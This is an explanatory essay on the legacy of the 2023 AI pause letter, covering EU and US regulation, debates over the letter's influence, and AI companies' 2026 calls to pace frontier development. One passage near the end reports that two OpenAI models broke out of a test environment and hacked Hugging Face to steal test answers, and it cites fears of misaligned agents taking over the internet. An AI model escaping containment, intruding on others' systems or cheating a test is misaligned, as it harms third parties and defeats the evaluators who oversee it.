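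The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it would be able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines from 2 August 2026. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can also demand access to a model for testing and ask the developer to withdraw or recall it. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, a kind of advance declaration that the letter's pause lacked.

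Aguirre's statement that the most powerful systems were "largely ungoverned" was accurate in March 2024. It is no longer accurate for models on sale in Europe, although much depends on how the AI Office uses its powers. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and it may be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

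The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delays the rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. In the amending regulation, the EU blamed the delay on unfinished technical standards and on member states that had been slow to set up their authorities.

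The delay holds back certification, because the postponed rules include the requirement that independent bodies approve some high-risk systems before sale. It does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Rules on marking AI-generated content took effect sooner, on 2 August 2026, though developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

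### Demand by demand

| The letter's demand | March 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of at least six months | None | None |
| Dedicated regulators | EU AI Office planned | EU AI Office has enforcement powers; no federal equivalent in the US |
| Tracking of systems and computing power | US reporting rules, above a very high threshold | US rules revoked; EU tracks large models but not clusters |
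| Provenance and watermarking | In the AI Act, not yet law | EU marking rules apply; they do not trace leaked models |
| Auditing and certification | Voluntary testing by governments | EU can test frontier models; certification of high-risk systems postponed |
| Liability for harm | Mostly general law | New EU product rules about to apply; no general federal AI statute in the US |
| Public funding for safety research | UK institute started; other governments planned to invest | UK institute still at work |
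| Institutions to cope with disruption | None set up by the order, the Declaration or the Act | Still none under the Act |

Aguirre somewhat overstated the problem when he complained that companies faced almost no liability for misuse of their systems, since victims could already sue for negligence or over a defective product. These suits were difficult because courts had not settled whether software counts as a product, or who should pay when one company trains a model, another builds an application on it and someone else misuses it.

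The EU has dealt with the first of these problems. Its revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not mass misinformation or several other harms on Aguirre's list. The Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In the United States, the Senate draft that Stan describes would place a duty of care on AI companies, but it was still under negotiation in September.

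Aguirre's example was deepfake pornography, and here the law has changed more. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It penalizes the people who post the images and the platforms, so a company that only supplies the image generator can avoid penalties. The Digital Omnibus closes that gap in Europe. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies that break the ban face fines, but the fines go to public budgets, and victims still have to sue for compensation.

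## Whether the letter changed anything

Governments later did several things the letter had asked for, but they might have done them anyway. Aguirre did not argue the point in his review, so most arguments for or against the letter's influence come from other people. Many of them judged it in the autumn of 2023, about six months after the letter, before Biden signed his order or the EU agreed on the final AI Act.

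### A failed demand that started a conversation

A common view that autumn was that the letter had got people talking but hadn't stopped anyone. Tegmark told Albergotti that the letter had "exploded into the public sphere", and pointed to Senate hearings and politicians who now felt comfortable asking about AI. Häggström said the signatories had put safety "on the public agenda". Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who also signed, told Analytics India Magazine that the "Overton window", the range of politically acceptable ideas, seemed to have shifted.

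All three were judging their own campaign. Axios, which had no part in it, came to a similar view in September 2023, writing that the organizers had lost the battle over the pause but "could be winning a longer-term fight" to slow AI down. It credited the letter with making deep fears about AI more normal to express, and listed what had followed, including worried voters, the White House's voluntary commitments and regulators hurrying to finish their rules "from Europe to China". The list doesn't show that the letter caused any of these. China's regulator, for example, published its draft rules for chatbots on 11 April 2023, 13 days after the letter became news, which is too soon for the letter to have prompted them.

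There is better evidence that many signatories wanted publicity from the start. In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed, and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Another signatory admitted they had not read the whole letter.

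Most of the signatories wanted to reach regulators or the public. Some also hoped to help the developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He guessed that they had slowed down, but the growth in training costs does not show a slowdown.

The sample is small and excludes everyone who refused to sign. But the interviews took place within about two months of the letter, so the answers are better evidence than what signatories said in the autumn.

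A poll can show whether the letter changed public opinion only if people were asked the same question before and after it. Tegmark cited a survey in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but he gave no earlier figure for comparison. The Pew Research Center, however, regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023.

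Pew's figures show that opinion barely moved for a year and then shifted by 14 points in eight months. The letter was published during those eight months, but the same period included the release of GPT-4, most of ChatGPT's early growth and several other warnings from prominent scientists, so the figures are consistent with the letter having had a large effect or none.

### Did it cost FLI its credibility?

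Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI developer Inflection, told Axios in September 2023 that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and acting as if only they cared about humanity. He thought they had lost the trust of the AI developers they would need to achieve anything. FLI was vulnerable to this criticism because its plan depended on the companies agreeing to coordinate, and it had described them as being in an "out-of-control race".

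Hoffman had a stake in the matter, since Inflection was building its own frontier model that year. The signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not generally think badly of developers. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said the companies were "not actively interested in destroying the world" but did not trust one another to stop.

Zvi Mowshowitz fears AI far more than most people do, but in 2026 he still thought the pause letter had been "a mistake", and he wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that he had said so at the time. He was replying to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who blamed alarmists for a backlash against AI safety. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), Amodei believed that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024. He complained that its loudest proponents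 had used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

Mowshowitz rejected this explanation even though he disliked the letter. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, and also on complacency, because many people took the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof that the warnings were overblown. Neither he nor Amodei offers evidence that isolates the letter's effect. Pew's later polls count against a backlash among the American public, since about half were still more concerned than excited about AI in 2024 and 2025. If the letter provoked a backlash, it was more likely among politicians, investors and developers.

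### Did it draw attention away from present harms?

The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. On 31 March 2023 its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a statement criticizing the letter. They supported some of its demands, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those demands. They thought the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power.

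Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a similar case two days earlier in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). They answered each of the letter's fears with a more immediate one. For example, the letter warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda, but Narayanan and Kapoor worried more about people relying on tools that get facts wrong.

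FLI replied in its FAQ that it was also concerned about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and that working on one kind of risk did not rule out working on the other. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with signatories support FLI. Most of the signatories they reached did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears, and many were more worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the exploitation of poorer countries. Gebru and her co-authors could fairly answer that these worries did not make the headlines.

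Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

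This is strong evidence against one version of the criticism, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. It does not show whether such stories take up newspaper space, research money or ministers' time, which are all more limited than a reader's capacity for worry. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals made that complaint in October 2023, when they wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the Bletchley summit had sidelined the people AI affected most. But lawmakers could evidently deal with present and future risks together, since Biden's order and the AI Act both covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as frontier models.

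### Did it ask for the wrong thing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. On 29 March 2023 he wrote in *Time* magazine that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and worldwide. By this standard, even a full six-month pause would have achieved little.

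In his Astral Codex Ten summary of the autumn 2023 debate, Scott Alexander reported that the organizers could not find anyone to defend the letter's actual request, even though many participants had signed it. He called the request "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it". Most people thought a six-month pause would not hurt the companies, which was probably true of OpenAI. If it did hurt them, the most safety-minded companies would be the most likely to comply and so would lose ground to the rest.

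A compromise helps to collect signatures. James Koppel, one of the interviewed signatories, said the aim was to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground". But a pause tied to test results, which METR and Hubinger later favored, might have been a better compromise for FLI. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities.

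Hendrycks objected to the method, telling Analytics India Magazine that if the leading companies had simply stopped, he was "not sure the impact would be that positive", because many others would have carried on. He proposed building a "pause button" that governments could press if AI started to look much more dangerous. The letter's fallback, a government moratorium, was a similar mechanism, but FLI did not say how to build it.

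### Testing for influence

These verdicts conflict partly because the critics define success differently. Tegmark looks at public discussion, Hoffman at goodwill among developers, and Yudkowsky at whether anyone stops. They also make different guesses about what would have happened without the letter, which are hard to check. The record does at least show whether a government was already working on a measure before March 2023, whether officials cited the letter, and whether the final measure contains anything the letter asked for.

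| | Already under way? | Did officials cite the letter? | Anything the letter asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Not publicly, though the White House had published a blueprint for an AI "bill of rights" in 2022 | Not in the order | Yes, reports on large training runs and computing clusters |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | No, Sunak announced it in June 2023 | Not in the declaration | In part, outside testing of new models |
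| EU AI Act | Yes, the Commission proposed it in April 2021 | Yes, in an open letter from twelve members of the European Parliament | Yes, duties for developers of the most powerful models |

The AI Act is the measure most clearly linked to the letter, but also the one most certain to have existed without it. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied with their own letter. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and asked President Biden and the European Commission's president to call a world summit.

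The Council of the EU had added general-purpose systems to its draft of the AI Act in December 2022, before the letter appeared. FLI had also been lobbying in Brussels for such rules before it wrote the letter, and that lobbying may have shaped the law more than the letter did. At most, the letter made members of the European Parliament more determined to pass rules that were already under discussion.

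It is easier to imagine the letter affecting the summit. On 29 March 2023, the day the letter became news, the British government published plans for light regulation of AI with no new regulator. Ten weeks later Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. The letter could have contributed to this change, but so could several other events in between. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said he had left Google and could now speak freely about AI's dangers. He had not signed the letter. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

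On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement was easier for them to sign because it didn't commit them to any particular action. Sunak quoted it in October when he set out his case for the summit, so it is more likely than the letter to have influenced him.

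The letter may have made the later warnings easier to give. Tegmark said he wanted people to feel safe speaking out, and within ten weeks Hinton and the heads of the leading companies had done so. But GPT-4 could have alarmed all of them independently of the letter, and FLI could just have been the first to publish. Hinton said his view had changed because the technology was improving so fast.

The letter's link to Biden's order is the weakest. White House staff had been working on AI policy before the letter and had plenty of other reasons to act in 2023, including ChatGPT's popularity. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about in the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI.

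The letter probably sped up a debate that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have started anyway, and it made slowing AI development one of the options under discussion. Outside the European Parliament, there is little evidence that it affected specific laws.

### The companies ask to slow down

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for something like a pause themselves. The first request came on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report on how far it had automated its own work. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and Anthropic warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. The company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and expected to use it if the other leading developers verifiably did too.

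FLI had asked for an immediate pause and left verification for later, whereas Anthropic wanted a way to verify a pause before one began and set no date. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The 2023 letter had specified none of these. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared AI development to a car with no brake pedal, according to Quartz (2026).

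Some critics saw little difference between the two requests. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, called the report a "pause revival" and argued that no global pause could work. It said the United States, China and other powers would not trust one another enough to stop or to let foreigners inspect their most advanced technology. Even if inspectors caught a powerful country cheating, it added, nobody could force that country to comply. Anthropic had acknowledged most of these problems, but its main answer was more research on verification, which would not make an unwilling government sign.

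The second request, a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", came on 28 July from more than 1,200 employees of AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

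This more modest request won support that FLI never had. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Amodei and several of his co-founders. In an early count, 546 signatures came from Anthropic, about 10% of its staff, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought the drafters had been clever to talk about "pacing" rather than a pause or shutdown. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who called the letter the first of its sort that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". If that view is typical, later drafters learned from FLI's letter partly what to avoid.

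The signatories had a more recent reason for alarm than anything FLI wrote in 2023. That month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Nolan reported that the breach had unnerved the industry, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the movement to that summer's unsettling jumps in models' abilities.

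The third request was the strongest. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". On 12 September he called for an immediate slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). Altman, Hassabis and Musk quickly agreed that a slower pace was necessary (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Of the four, only Musk had signed the pause letter.

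In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators fill one of the letter's largest gaps, because it demanded a verifiable pause without saying who would verify it.

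Amodei is the only one of the three to mention the 2023 letter. He links to it and writes that pausing "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. He says he changed his mind because, in 2026, AI began to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

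Neither Anthropic's report nor the employees' statement mentions the letter. It may still have influenced them, since a company has little reason to credit campaigners who accused it of recklessness, and people often forget where they first heard an idea. But the reasons Amodei and the employees give would have been just as strong if FLI had never written anything.

His argument that 2023 was too early is convincing for laboratory research and matches what supporters of a later pause were saying at the time. It is weaker for institutions, because governments did not need powerful models to start tracking chips or training inspectors. Anthropic noted in June that the inspection systems behind earlier arms treaties had taken decades to build, and added, "We don't have that long." If governments had begun when FLI asked them to, they would have had a three-year head start on the system Amodei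 now wants.
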